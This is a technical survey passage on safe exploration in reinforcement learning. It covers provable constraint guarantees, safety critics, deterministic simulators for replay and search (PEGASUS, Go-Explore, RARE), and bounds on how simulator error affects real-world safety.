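Two papers from 2026 prove that every policy an agent runs during learning satisfies its constraints with high probability. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with finitely many states and actions, several rewards to balance, and unknown transitions and costs. Their agent starts with a known policy whose expected cost γ is strictly below the limit d. At the start of each episode, it runs either this policy or a new candidate. If the candidate's cost could be as high as U, and U exceeds d, it runs the known policy with probability:

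ψ = (U − d) / (U − γ)

The earlier example, in which the agent explores freely in up to 22% of episodes, uses d = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and U = 1. As the agent learns, U falls towards the candidate's true cost, so a good candidate runs more often.

"Zero violation" here refers to expected cost, so an individual episode can still have a high cost. In the first episode the agent has learned nothing yet, and the candidate acts at random. If d = 10, γ = 4 and an episode has 100 steps that each cost at most 1, then U is 100 and ψ is 90/96. The algorithm can therefore act at random for a whole episode with a probability of about 6% and still have zero violation.

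Li and colleagues also cover the case where a strictly safe policy exists but the agent does not know it. The agent must then search for one, and the proof guarantees only that the total violation stops growing, though that total can be large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a problem with 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps per episode, in which some policy stays 1 below the limit, requires a run of about 3 million episodes.

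Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address the training of language models on people's judgements of their answers. Here too, the constraints apply to averages, in this case of harmlessness. The algorithm maximises:

helpfulness + η · log(margin)

The margin is how far average harmlessness exceeds the required level, and η is a small positive number. As the margin approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy away from the required level. The algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of the margin and limits each update to removing at most half of the margin. A margin of 0.4 can fall to 0.2 and then to 0.1, but no update can take it below zero. The guarantee also covers the slightly altered policies the algorithm tests to see which changes help. It assumes a starting policy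 with a positive margin and known limits on how fast the averages can change.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters, training only an add-on with 8 parameters. None of the policies their method ran broke the constraint, while 43.5% of the main policies of a standard method did. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the standard method. Each run used over 150 million judgements, which came from a program that imitated 256 evaluators per question. Real people could not supply that many, so the method would need far fewer to be practical.

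### Estimating the probability of failure

Safety critics offer weaker guarantees but scale better. A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure, and the agent discards actions with a high estimate. In 2021, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and others published conservative safety critics, which deliberately overestimate the probability of failure. According to As and colleagues, that work puts an upper bound on the probability that a policy update breaks the constraint, and related critics have achieved good results on real hardware.

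Like a learned filter, a critic can handle camera images or dozens of joint angles, but it usually needs examples of failure. Its threshold also permits some failures, which add up over many episodes. The 2026 methods limit expected cost, which also permits failures. Their main advantage over critics is a proof that the average cost stays within the limit. SafeMDP and the method of Bıyık and colleagues are stricter because they are designed to keep the agent out of every unsafe state.

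### Cliffs, gaps and the first safe region

The assumption that safety varies smoothly fails at a cliff. Suppose a robot on a plateau uses the height of the ground under its wheels as its safety measurement. After fifty identical readings, a Gaussian process confidently predicts more flat ground, so the robot may classify the area beyond the edge as safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* acknowledges that safe exploration is impossible if danger can increase abruptly without warning and the agent has no prior knowledge of it.

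Sometimes a different measurement solves the problem. The cart's distance to the drop, minus its braking distance, changes by only 1 per position and at most 2 per unit of speed. But the designer has to know there may be a drop and fit a sensor that can detect it from a distance.

A learned critic also tends to rate doomed states near the boundary as recoverable. This happens because, as Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues point out, the time needed to recover is finite in recoverable states and infinite in doomed ones, while a neural network's output varies continuously. They reduced this error by also training the network to estimate how close the agent would come to failure.

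Danger can also separate one safe region from another. A rover that can't certify the bed of a ravine will never reach the far side, however safe and rewarding it is, and the proofs compare the agent only with what it could reach by safe expansion. Even a safe passage can be a barrier if its safety margin is small. If a robot moves between points 1 metre apart and the margin can change by 0.2 per metre, a robot in a corridor with a margin of 0.15 can't certify the next point. Brogat-Motte and colleagues found that regions close to the safety threshold slow exploration and can stop it. With a required safety probability of 0.9, their model's mean squared error in predicting the safety of control plans was 0.70, compared with 0.002 when exploration was unrestricted.

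All these methods must also be given an initial safe region or policy. As and colleagues suggest getting it from a simulator or recorded demonstrations, and SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, expands from a policy trained in a simulator. A mistake in it is hard to correct. SafeMDP sets the lower bound on each starting state's safety at the safety threshold and never lowers it, so later measurements can't remove a dangerous state from the starting set.

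Finally, measuring takes time that the agent could spend earning reward. SafeMDP maps everything it can safely reach, including places without reward. In ActSafe's theorem, the required length of the first phase grows at least with the sixth power of the number of steps per episode, so doubling the steps multiplies that length by at least 64. Ten episodes were enough for the pendulum, so the bound seems very loose. The first phase is most useful when reward is hard to find, as in the tasks that rewarded only success. If reward is plentiful near the start, an agent may do just as well by widening its safe region only when a better policy lies outside it.

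## What determinism in a simulator makes possible

The safe starting policy that these methods need often comes from a simulator. If the simulator is deterministic, a developer can learn more from each simulated crash by repeating the run exactly, going back to any point in it, and trying something else from there.

### Replay, restoration and branching

To replay a run, a developer needs only its starting state, random seed and list of actions. Suppose the cart starts at x = 2 with v = 2. It speeds up and reaches x = 5 at v = 3, coasts to x = 8, then brakes to v = 2 and goes over the edge at x = 10. Every replay ends the same way, so the developer can rerun the accident and take extra measurements.

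Restoration loads a saved copy of the simulator's state without rerunning the steps before it. This helps a developer find the mistake behind an accident, which may come well before the accident. No action can save the cart at x = 8 with v = 3, but at x = 5 it could still have braked, so the mistake was to coast there. A run that has left the safe set can't return to it, so the developer can restore the state in the middle of the run, test whether recovery is still possible, and repeat with the half in which recovery became impossible. In a run of 1,000 steps, the developer can find the last recoverable state in about ten tests.

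Branching means restoring one state several times and taking a different action each time. At x = 5 and v = 3 there are three branches, each followed by full braking:

| First action | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | x = 7, v = 2; then x = 8, v = 1; then x = 8, v = 0 | The cart stops |
| Coast | x = 8, v = 3; then x = 10, v = 2 | The cart goes over the edge |
| Speed up (v is already at its maximum) | x = 8, v = 3; then x = 10, v = 2 | The cart goes over the edge |

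One run per action is enough to tell which of the cart's actions are safe. A successful run proves that the action is safe in the simulator, because it ends in a state where the cart can stay forever. A failed run proves only that the action fails when this fallback policy follows it. For the cart, this means the action is unsafe, since no policy stops the cart sooner than full braking. For a more complicated machine, a different policy might have succeeded after the same action. The filter by Oh and colleagues that simulates ahead uses the same test, so it also blocks any safe action after which its fallback policy fails.

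A random simulator can also restore a saved state, but what happens next varies. In both kinds of simulator, the saved copy has to be complete. If it contains the cart's position and speed but not its brake temperature, a restored run can differ from the original.

### How many runs a random simulator needs

If random gusts push the cart, one successful run shows only that an action can succeed. Suppose it fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, n has to be large enough that:

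0.999^n ≤ 0.05

This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 failure-free runs for one action in one state. Checking all three actions in each of the cart's 40 harmless states would take about 360,000 runs, compared with 120 in the deterministic simulator. The required number is roughly 3/p, so a limit of 1 in a million takes 3 million runs. If one run fails, a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 runs.

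Measuring a failure probability can take far more runs than showing that it is small. Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an event by sampling runs from a model. *RECREG* (2026), which describes a shielding method, gives the number of runs m that keeps the error of the estimate within ε/2 with confidence 1 − δ:

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

Estimating a failure probability to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million runs. The formula for this number also has to cover probabilities near one half, where results vary most, so it gives more runs than rare failures need. When a model is small enough that every transition probability can be listed, *RECREG* also gives an exact method, which needs roughly one matrix multiplication per time step and no sampling.

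### PEGASUS: chance as an input

Most simulators generate their random numbers internally. Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, made those numbers an input instead:

next state = g(s, a, p)

Here p is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and g is an ordinary function with no randomness of its own. If a gust carries the moving cart one position further with probability 0.1, g adds that position whenever p is at most 0.1. The method then works as follows:

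1. Draw a starting state and a list of random numbers, one for each time step. Together they form a scenario.
2. Draw m scenarios in this way and keep them fixed.
3. Run a policy in every scenario, using the first random number at the first step, the next at the next step, and so on. Average the m returns.
4. Adjust the policy, run it in the same scenarios, and repeat until the average stops improving.

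Within a scenario, the gusts come at the same moments under every policy, so the average return depends only on the policy. Standard optimisation methods can then search for the policy that maximises it.

Comparing two policies on the same scenarios is also more precise, because both face the same random events. Suppose each policy's returns have a standard deviation of 10, and the two sets of returns have a correlation of 0.95 when the seeds match. The difference in returns has a variance of 100 + 100 − 2 × 95 = 10, compared with 200 for independent runs, so matched seeds give the same precision with a twentieth as many runs.

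Giving a program the same seed may not achieve this. If one policy causes a collision and the program draws an extra random number to simulate it, every later draw shifts and the gusts come at different times. Assigning each number to a particular time step prevents that.

Ng and Jordan proved a bound on the number of scenarios, m, that the method needs when there are finitely many actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated return of every policy in a chosen class is within ε of its true value if m is at least a certain polynomial in d, R/ε, log(1/δ) and 1/(1 − γ). R is the largest possible reward, and d is the class's VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of behaviour its policies can produce. The policy that does best in the scenarios then has a true return within 2ε of the best in the class. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound. An earlier method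 by Kearns, Mansour and Ng had a similar guarantee, but its computation grew exponentially with the number of time steps.

The bound contains unspecified constants, but for a finite set of N policies, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality gives an explicit number:

m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one policy requires 185 scenarios, and 65,536 policies require 739. The paper's first experiment had that many policies, on a small grid where 20% of moves went in a random direction. In practice, the search found good policies with very few scenarios.

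In the other experiment, a simulated rider had to cycle to a goal 1 km away without falling over. The search used 30 scenarios and produced a policy in each of ten attempts. In 500 test rides, none took a route longer than about 1.07 km, while policies from earlier work by Randløv and Alstrøm typically rode about 7 km. Ng and others later used PEGASUS with a simulator fitted to recorded flights to train controllers for a real autonomous helicopter.

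The theorem is about average return, so it is little help in assessing the risk of rare disasters. Even for a policy chosen in advance, 30 rides without a fall rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The evidence is weaker still for a policy chosen because it did well in those 30 scenarios, so testing its safety requires new ones.

### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

Random exploration rarely finds a reward that depends on a long, exact sequence of actions. After reaching a promising place, the agent has to get back there before it can explore further. If 10% of its actions are random and each one spoils the sequence, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call this problem derailment. Their algorithm avoids it by exploring only after it has returned:

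1. Choose a state from an archive of saved states, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Restore that state in the simulator.
3. Take random actions from there for a short time.
4. Save any state that is new, along with the actions that led to it. If the run found a better route to a known state, replace the old route.

The algorithm keeps the archive small by treating similar states as one. In an Atari game, for example, it shrinks each screen image to a few grey blocks and groups the screens that then look the same.

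A lock with 100 positions shows how much determinism can help. At each position, one of three actions leads to the next position and the other two end the attempt. Guessing the whole sequence at random succeeds on average once in 3^100 attempts. If the agent instead replays the part it has already solved and then tries one more action, it needs at most 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 15,150 steps. If it can restore the simulator to the last solved position, it needs at most 300. In the Atari experiments, restoring states instead of replaying actions cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold.

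This exploration phase produces a fixed list of actions that works only if nothing varies. A robustification phase then trains a policy to achieve the same result despite random disturbances. This second phase starts the agent near the end of the recorded run and trains it until it scores at least as well as the recording did from that point. It then moves the starting point back a little and repeats the process until the agent can play from the beginning. On the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method succeeded in 40% of attempts with a single recording and in all five attempts with ten.

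In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues applied an improved version of Go-Explore to eleven difficult Atari games, with disturbances during testing. It averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method, and 6,954 on *Pitfall*, where earlier methods had scored nothing. In another test, a simulated robot arm received a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. PPO, a standard algorithm, never earned that reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful sequences within 20 million frames, and robustification turned them into reliable policies in 198 of 200 runs.

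These experiments measured scores, and the search can fail any number of times, so it isn't a method of safe exploration for a real machine. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a similar search could collect many different catastrophes in a simulator and so help an agent explore safely in the real world, but they did not test this.

"First return, then explore" also tests a version of Go-Explore that works without restoring saved simulator states. This version trains a policy to travel back to saved places, so it can learn in a random environment from the start. With some hand-coded knowledge of the game, it averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the version that restores states averaged 1.7 million with similar knowledge.

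### Restarting where the policy is weak

Theorists have also asked what a learner gains when it can return to any state it has already visited, an ability they call local simulator access. One advantage is that the learner can try the same action in the same state many times and so tell a bad action from bad luck. Without this access, it might never see the same state twice in a large random environment. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that earlier work had proved benefits for learners whose estimates are linear functions of a state's features. Theorists had proved almost nothing about neural networks in large state spaces, the case the paper studies.

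Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, use restoration to concentrate training on states where the policy could be safer. Their method, RARE, regularly stops training and evaluates the current policy from each state in an archive by statistical model checking. It then estimates the regret in each state:

regret = best result so far from nearby states − current result

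If the current policy reaches the goal from a state in 40% of runs, and an earlier policy reached it in 90% from a similar state, the regret is 0.5. One variant of RARE starts more episodes in states with high regret, and another trains more often on the data from such episodes.

RARE was tested on a racetrack where a car must reach the goal without hitting a wall, even though its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail. On one map, the car trained with RARE reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.5 for standard deep Q-learning, but it still failed in about a quarter of runs.

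Evaluation can take many runs. By the formula in *RECREG*, estimating each state's success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 runs, so every evaluation of an archive of 100 states takes about 74,000. The regret estimate can also be wrong at the edge of the safe set. The cart can stop from x = 9 with v = 1 but not with v = 2. If the program counts these as nearby states, the state with v = 2 will always appear to have room for improvement.

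*Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Scherer, 2025) extended the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. The extended method often improved the robots' survival or made results more consistent on a circle-driving task, but the benefit depended on the robot, the task and the reward. Scherer first had to modify Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of safety tests, because it could not restore states.

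### How repeatable real simulators are

The scatter that Chance and colleagues measured in the driving simulator CARLA depended strongly on what happened in the scene. They used a fixed time step and ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times:

| Scenario | Largest deviation, all runs | Largest deviation before any collision, at 75% load or less |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
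| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | almost zero | almost zero |

In the scenario where a car hit a pedestrian, a second, uninvolved car also began to deviate about five seconds later. This matters for safety research because developers most want to replay accidents, and here accidents were the least repeatable events.

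Too few repeats can miss the problem. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, 100 repeats would all agree about 74% of the time. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the largest deviation rather than the average.

Chance and colleagues could not remove the variation by changing settings. The game engine's options for greater determinism made no significant difference. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation under heavy load but did not eliminate it, and fixing the program to one processor core reduced it by only 2%. These results apply to one computer and one version of CARLA, so they advise developers to measure their own systems.

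Physics engines that run on graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations at once, and Chance and colleagues note that programs generally can't guarantee the order. A different order can change how the results are rounded. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can grow quickly. If an initial difference of 10^−16 metres doubles ten times a second, it exceeds 1 cm in less than five seconds. A GPU engine may therefore gain speed but lose exact replay, unless its developers enforce a fixed order.

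Giving up speed can be worth it for debugging. Mozilla developed rr to catch intermittent software faults, and it runs all of a program's processes on a single core so that it can control their order. Chance and colleagues suggest building a driving simulator on the same principle.

### Memorised action sequences

The main danger of determinism is that an agent can succeed without learning to respond to its situation. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games used to test learning algorithms, each game started in the same state and the same actions always led to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one, and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one.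 In a 2015 comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The researchers then introduced sticky actions. At each time step, with probability 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. They trained the Brute and DQN, a standard deep learning method, with and without this disturbance:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
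|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score in all three games, while DQN changed little. In the deterministic version of *Asterix*, the Brute had looked twice as good as DQN.

A memorised sequence of actions can be fatal for the cart. Starting from rest at x = 0, it can speed up three times to reach x = 6 at v = 3, then brake three times and stop exactly at x = 9. This works every time in a deterministic simulator. With sticky actions, the first attempt to brake has a 25% chance of failing. The cart then arrives at x = 9 still at v = 3, and no later reaction can stop it in time, so a safe policy has to start braking earlier.

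A random start is not enough to expose memorisation. Some researchers had made the agent wait for a random number of frames before playing, but Machado and colleagues point out that the game remains deterministic afterwards, so methods like the Brute still do well. Sticky actions create uncertainty throughout the run. *Dopamine* (2018) reports that they usually lower scores somewhat, even for ordinary learning methods. The software framework it describes for such experiments turns sticky actions on by default.

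An optimiser can also overfit its policy to a fixed set of random seeds. Ng and Jordan construct an extreme example with infinitely many actions, each of which wins with probability one half. The simulator links each action to a different set of winning random numbers. For any finite list of random numbers, some action wins on all of them, so its estimated success rate is 100% although its true rate is 50%. A longer list doesn't help in this example, but testing the chosen action on new random numbers reveals the error.

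### When to put the randomness back

Fixed seeds help answer questions about a particular run, such as why the cart crashed or whether another action would have prevented the crash. They also help when it is hard to find any successful behaviour. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that if only the final policy must cope with randomness, there is no reason to make the search harder by including randomness from the start.

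A developer who repairs a fault can replay the original crash to check that it no longer happens, but the repair may work only for that random seed. The policy must therefore be tested on other seeds before anyone relies on it. Showing with 95% confidence that the repaired policy fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 failure-free runs on seeds not used in training or repair.

Some problems need randomness during the search as well. In poker, no sequence of actions reliably produces two aces, so saving a game with a lucky hand does not help a policy get that hand again. A search in a deterministic simulator may find a fast route along a cliff edge that no policy can follow safely in wind. Ecoffet and colleagues saw lower scores after robustification in three of their eleven games, and in *Gravitar* the average fell by 43%. Exploring with disturbances would show sooner that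 such routes are unreliable, but evaluating each route would take more runs.

The disturbances also have to resemble those of the real system. Sticky actions imitate a delayed response, but a real cart's brakes may be weaker than the simulated ones, so some developers also use domain randomization to vary the physics. A new seed changes only what the simulator randomizes, so if the simulator doesn't model wind, runs with 3,000 different seeds will all test the cart in still air.

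## Learning about danger in simulation, and what simulator error does to safety

A developer can easily collect thousands of simulated crashes and study what came before each one, though only for dangers that the simulator includes. A program trained on these records can then warn an agent in a new environment before it has had an accident there. How reliable the warnings are depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system.

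### Learning to recognise danger

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic on one set of tasks, then used it to restrict an agent learning new ones. They tested this on navigation, four-legged walking and turning an object in a robot hand. The agent had far fewer accidents, such as falling or dropping the object, and learned faster than agents trained with earlier methods.

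Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, used a simpler predictor. Their agent has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle that moves up and down. It first trains in a copy of the environment where collisions have no real consequences, which can be a simulator or a closed-off part of the real site. The procedure is:

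1. Let an agent learn in a 10 × 10 grid for 4,000 episodes, with 60% of its actions chosen at random.
2. Go back over each collision and mark the states from the last two steps before it as dangerous.
3. Train a classifier to recognise dangerous states from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them.
4. Put a new agent in an unfamiliar 15 × 15 grid with five blocked cells, and let it learn for 2,000 episodes with 20% of its actions random.
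5. Whenever the classifier flags the current state, hand control to a fixed safe policy. This policy waits if the obstacle is approaching. If the agent is in the obstacle's path, it moves out of the way first.

The researchers ran this 20 times in each of three grids, with Q-learning and with SARSA, a related algorithm that takes the agent's own random actions into account when it values a state. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in a collision:

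| Grid | Q-learning alone | Q-learning with classifier | SARSA alone | SARSA with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The protected agents also reached the goal more often. Waiting may explain part of the benefit, since only the safe policy had an action for standing still. The classifier labeled about 92% of states correctly, but its F1 score of 0.83 implies about two errors (missed dangers or false alarms) for every five dangers it caught. Entezami and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone in sensitive fields such as medicine.

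The procedure flags a state when careless actions from it led to a collision, so the agent can often still escape from a flagged state. For example, if the cart coasts from x = 5 with v = 3, it goes over the edge two steps later, so the procedure would flag that state even though braking there is safe. If a heavier cart needed ten steps to stop, the procedure would have to look back further.

### Searching for rare failures

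Random exploration mostly finds common failures. To find rare ones, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and others introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 for an aircraft collision avoidance system. A second learner controls the disturbances. It earns reward for causing a failure and loses reward for using unlikely disturbances, so it searches for the most likely way to make the system fail.

Suppose each of the cart's attempts to brake fails with probability 0.01, and the cart starts braking at x = 3 with v = 3. It can still stop in time after one failed attempt, but some combinations of two failures send it over the edge. The chance of this is about 0.0004, so random simulation needs about 2,500 runs on average to find an accident. A search that chooses which attempts fail can try the most likely combinations first. One run has no failures, three have one (at speed 3, 2 or 1) and six have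 two. Four of those six send the cart over the edge, so the search finds an accident by its seventh run at the latest.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) search for situations at the edge of what a policy can handle. They train a policy, sample its runs, and draw two boundaries around the states where it seems safe. For example, the strict boundary might allow a 1% chance of breaking the safety rules and the lenient one 5%, both with a confidence level that the developer chooses. States between the boundaries count as "tentatively unsafe", and a generative network that has learned what the environment's states look like produces new starting states there. The policy then trains again from these states.

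This second round of training is meant to bring the two boundaries closer together, which gives a more precise estimate of how safe the policy is. In tests on standard simulated tasks, it narrowed the gap much more effectively than random disturbances or random actions. The method labels whole runs as safe or unsafe, so it can also enforce rules about quantities such as a vehicle's average speed. But the guarantees assume that runs in training are representative of runs in deployment, and simulator error can make this false.

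### A fault the simulator leaves out

A simulator with perfect brakes classifies the state x = 6 with v = 3 as safe, because x + v(v − 1)/2 is exactly 9. The cart can brake to x = 8, then to x = 9, and stop there. But if the real brakes fail once, on the first step, the cart arrives at x = 9 still at v = 3 and goes over the edge whatever it does next.

A cart whose brakes fail at speed v travels v extra positions before it begins to slow down. To survive one failure, it needs:

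x + v + v(v − 1)/2 = x + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 9

At v = 3, the last safe position moves from x = 6 to x = 3. The safe set shrinks from 36 states to 30. If the brakes can fail any number of times, only a stationary cart is safe.

A policy trained for speed is likely to use the states that are no longer safe, since the fastest way to stop at x = 9 passes through x = 6 at v = 3. A shield computed from the faulty simulator would allow this. A classifier trained on simulated crashes might flag the state, but the safe policy would then brake, and braking is the action that fails.

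### How small errors add up

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a bound that links the error at each step to a policy's total expected cost:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + (c_max / (1 − γ)) × (e₀ + γe_T / (1 − γ))

Here c_max is the highest possible cost of one step, and e₀ measures how much the simulator's starting states differ from the real ones. Similarly, e_T measures how much its predictions of the next state differ from reality, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. Both e₀ and e_T are total variation distances. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

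With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, e₀ = 0 and e_T = 0.001, the bound allows an error of up to 9.9. A policy would need a simulated cost of 15.1 or less to guarantee that its real cost stays within a limit of 25.

An error of one in a thousand has such a large effect because one wrong transition can change everything after it. If e_T is 0.001 at every step, the chance that the simulated and real runs have diverged by step t is at most 0.001t. In the worst case, the real system then incurs a cost of 1 at every later step while the simulated one incurs none. Summing 0.99^t × 0.001t over all steps gives a bound of 0.001 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 9.9. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the effective horizon about ten times longer and the bound about 100 times higher.

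The bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the cart brakes from x = 6 at v = 3, and each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.001. It goes over the edge with probability 0.003, which adds about 0.003 to its expected cost. The bound gives 0.29, because it allows for a cost of 1 at every step after a failure, but the fall costs 1 only once. Total variation also treats small errors like large ones. If a deterministic simulator always places a robot 1 millimetre away from its true position, the predicted and real states never match, so e_T is 1. The bound is then 9,900, although the total cost can't exceed 100.

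Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, bound the probability of staying safe when the training model leaves out part of the machine. Their example is a quadrotor, which moves sideways by tilting. The simplified model assumes that the quadrotor takes up any requested tilt at once, but in the full model a low-level controller has to produce the tilt and lags behind. They prove that:

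P(safe until step T) ≥ 1 − δ − L(q₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

The policy's chance of failure in the simplified model is at most δ. The initial tilt error is q₀, and D is the most the requested tilt can change in total over the run. The constant α is the share of the tilt error that remains after each step, β is how much each change in the requested tilt adds to the error, and L is how strongly a tilt error affects the quadrotor's movement.

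Suppose δ = 0.01, L = 0.002 per degree, q₀ = 0, β = 0.5 and D = 20 degrees. A responsive controller with α = 0.5 gives a guarantee of 95%, while a sluggish one with α = 0.9 gives 79%. A developer can therefore improve safety by installing a better controller, without retraining the policy. The theorem assumes that the quadrotor moves identically in both models when its tilt is the same, so it doesn't cover gusts of wind that neither model includes.

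### Policies that work only in the simulator

Training can make simulator errors more harmful, because it searches for the policy with the highest simulated reward. If an error makes a dangerous shortcut look good, the search is likely to find it. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) prove in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* that the best policy in a simulator can be impossible to carry out in reality. Their proof uses a world with five states, where the shortest simulated path to the goal goes through a state that is a dead end in the real world. A robot that follows this path gets stuck, although a longer route would have worked.

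They also give the example of a robot arm reaching for a light bulb. The simulator leaves out a barrier between the arm and the bulb, so the policy that performs best in simulation moves straight towards the bulb and hits the barrier.

The proof shows only that such cases exist, but the team's experiments with a real robot hand produced similar failures. A policy trained without restrictions in simulation learned to screw in a light bulb by twisting so hard that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table. Another learned to push a ball by striking the table and trapping the ball, which relied on how the simulator handled contact. Penalising departures from a policy trained on real data made extreme behaviour rarer, but the robot still dragged its fingers along the table and damaged one.

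The team's own method, SCORE, allows only actions that a policy trained on real demonstrations can already produce. This policy turns a random input into an action. SCORE leaves the policy unchanged and learns in simulation which inputs to choose and how to make a small correction to the resulting action. On eight real tasks, average success rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative.

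The theory assumes that recombining the demonstrated actions never leads to something impossible in the real world, and that the remaining policies rank in the same order in the simulator as in reality. The method also can't find a behaviour that the base policy never produces. If the cart's human driver had never gone faster than v = 1, a policy limited strictly to the driver's actions would be slow, but it could survive one brake failure anywhere up to x = 8.

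### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomization is the usual way to prepare a policy for simulator error. The developer trains it on many variants of the simulator with, for example, different masses, friction and brake strengths, hoping that the real system resembles one of them. With a safety constraint, the problem becomes:

maximise the average reward over all variants

subject to the average cost over all variants ≤ d

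*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a policy can meet this limit in training and exceed it in reality. The average cost across variants can be low even when the cost in one variant is high. Suppose the brakes fail in one variant out of ten, and a policy drives through x = 6 at v = 3. Its average cost is 0.1, so it meets a limit of 0.1. If the real cart has the faulty brakes, it goes over the edge.

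Every variant can also be wrong in the same direction. In an example from the paper, an agent takes one action and then stays forever in one of two states. The risky state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. With a simulator error of 0.1, the probabilities of ending up in the risky state are:

| Action | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 |
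| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With γ = 0.9, the risky state has a total cost of 9. If the limit is 5.4, action A just meets it in every simulator, and the agent chooses A because it earns more reward than B. In reality, A has a cost of 6.3, which exceeds the limit, while B would have met it with a cost of 5.4. Adding more simulator variants with the same error doesn't change the result.

Widening the range of variants doesn't always help either. In a test with a simulated race car, the training variants at first had throttle limits between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers widened this range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9, but the trained policies still exceeded the cost limit in the test simulator.

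### SPiDR: treating disagreement as a cost

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a penalty wherever the variants disagree. At each training step, it runs the same action from the same state in several variants and compares the resulting states. The agent then trains with a higher cost:

c_train(s, a) = c(s, a) + λw(s, a)

The disagreement w is the variance of the predictions, summed over all the state variables, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

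Suppose there are three variants of the cart and the brakes fail in one of them. When the cart brakes at x = 6 with v = 3, two variants predict x = 8 and v = 2, and the third predicts x = 9 and v = 3. The variance is 0.22 for both position and speed, so w = 0.44. Stopping from v = 3 takes at least three braking steps, each with this penalty, while stopping from v = 1 can take just one. A large enough λ therefore makes the agent drive slowly. But the penalty for braking is the same at x = 0, where one failure does no harm, because it measures how uncertain the next state is, which is only an indirect sign of danger.

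The theory behind SPiDR starts from another bound on real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, the average distance the simulated states would have to move to match the real ones. L is the fastest rate at which the expected future cost changes from one state to another. For the robot that is always 1 millimetre off, W is 1 millimetre. If L is one unit of cost per metre and γ = 0.99, the correction is about 0.1, compared with 9,900 in the total variation bound.

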